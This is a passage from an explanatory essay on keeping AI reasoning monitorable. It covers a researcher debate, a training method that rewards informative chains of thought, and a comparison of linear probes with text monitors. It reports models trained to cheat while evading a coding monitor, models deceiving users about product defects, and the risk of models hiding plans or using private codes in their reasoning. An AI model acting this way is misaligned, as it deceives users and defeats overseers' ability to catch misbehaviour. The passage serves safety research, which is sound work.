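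Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people shouldn't break a useful tool early just because it will break one day, especially without a replacement. He also denied that the method was fundamentally unsound. He said researchers, many of them at OpenAI, have developed ways to measure how far they can rely on it. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called readable reasoning the best current tool for safety and said losing it would be a major tragedy. He wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he was worried that developers would keep adding loops.

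Achiam is probably right about the long term, and Shavit and Nanda about the next few years. In practice, they disagree about whether protecting readable reasoning takes effort away from better methods. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged a version of this risk in 2025. They thought that training a model's reasoning directly might improve its alignment, in which case a firm promise never to interfere with the chain of thought would block a useful technique. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* also comes to acknowledge a real risk that policies could backfire. It ends undecided, but still guesses that readable reasoning is worth preserving.

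Recent evidence strengthens Achiam's case. OpenAI found that better pretraining also lets models do more without written reasoning, so even a perfectly enforced ban on loops and hidden-state feedback would slow the decline but not stop it. Limits on architecture would still be useful, because deep recurrence could cause in one release a loss that ordinary progress would spread over several. But they would mostly delay the loss, and their value depends on what developers do with the extra time.

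### Training models to be easier to monitor

One option is to train models to write more informative reasoning. Rewarding a model when a monitor understands it correctly could teach the model to satisfy that particular monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output, without using a monitor.

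The model answers the same question several times. For each answer, the method compares how likely the answer is after the reasoning that produced it with how likely it is on average across all the sampled chains:

reward = [log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log (average P(answer | each chain))] / answer length

Suppose there are two reasoning chains and a one-token answer. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after both, the reward is zero because the reasoning made no difference. The method caps the reward for the most informative quarter of chains, so training concentrates on the rest.

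A model could learn a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising changes in how the model gets from a given chain of thought to an output. The model can still choose different words, but giving the same words new meanings incurs the penalty.

They first tested whether this could repair models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative:

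| Damage | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to evade a monitor on coding tasks | Cheating that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| The same | Honest work wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Training on documents about hiding product defects | Deceptive answers that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| The same | Answers that denied a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |

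Part of the improvement came from the models misbehaving less rather than admitting more. The third test used a 120-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to write shorter reasoning. The repair recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability on difficult science questions while keeping 80 percent of the token savings, but it recovered only 24 percent on competition mathematics. These results are relevant to Astra because its shorter chains account for much of the decline in its monitorability.

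*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three other training methods, including one that rewards the model according to a monitor's judgement. Monitorability generally improved, but the size of the gain depended on the method, the model and the monitor. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* presents a framework for predicting which training rewards will make reasoning harder to monitor. A developer could use it to avoid some of that damage.

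These results are promising, but they address only part of the problem. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model has to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. Monitorability training strengthens the tendency but doesn't restore the need, which shrinks as models become able to do more in their activations. A model could still hide a plan short enough to work out without text. Anwar and colleagues used models with deliberately created faults and didn't test whether the gains survive later training or pressure to evade monitors. A leading developer should try the method on a real model, which would take fairly few resources.

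### Reading activations instead

If models reason in activations instead of text, monitors will have to read the activations. The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations, such as whether an answer will be harmful. Anwar and colleagues compared a probe with a language model that read the written reasoning, using each to predict from part of a chain of thought whether a 7-billion-parameter model would give an unsafe answer. The table shows their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on safe and unsafe answers. Guessing would score 50 percent.

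| Test set | Text monitor, before training | Text monitor, after | Probe, before training | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 80.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 73.6 |

The probe did better in every comparison, and training the model to write more informative reasoning helped the probe as well. Activations can therefore contain useful warning signs that a text monitor misses. But a probe has to be trained on labelled examples of the problem, whereas someone reading a chain of thought can notice a problem nobody anticipated. The model in these comparisons also reasoned in words, so the results don't show that a probe would work on a model that had developed its own concepts over thousands of hidden steps.

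To read latent reasoning, developers would want a tool that translates activations into language. Researchers have begun to build such tools, called natural language autoencoders, but Davies and Bearman found no validated translator for neuralese. A translation can also read well but be wrong, and it is hard to check without another record of the model's reasoning. The words might also become a code, which is why Redwood Research doesn't count text that encodes activations as readable reasoning.

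Researchers disagree about how soon interpretability tools could replace chain-of-thought monitoring. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon predicted in September 2026 that within a year, monitors based on interpretability would be at least as good as chain-of-thought monitors in every respect. Greenblatt doubted that strong interpretability would arrive so quickly, and noted that the prediction could also come true if chain-of-thought monitoring lost nearly all its value. Developers that give up readable reasoning before interpretability-based monitors work would be relying on those monitors to improve as roon predicted.
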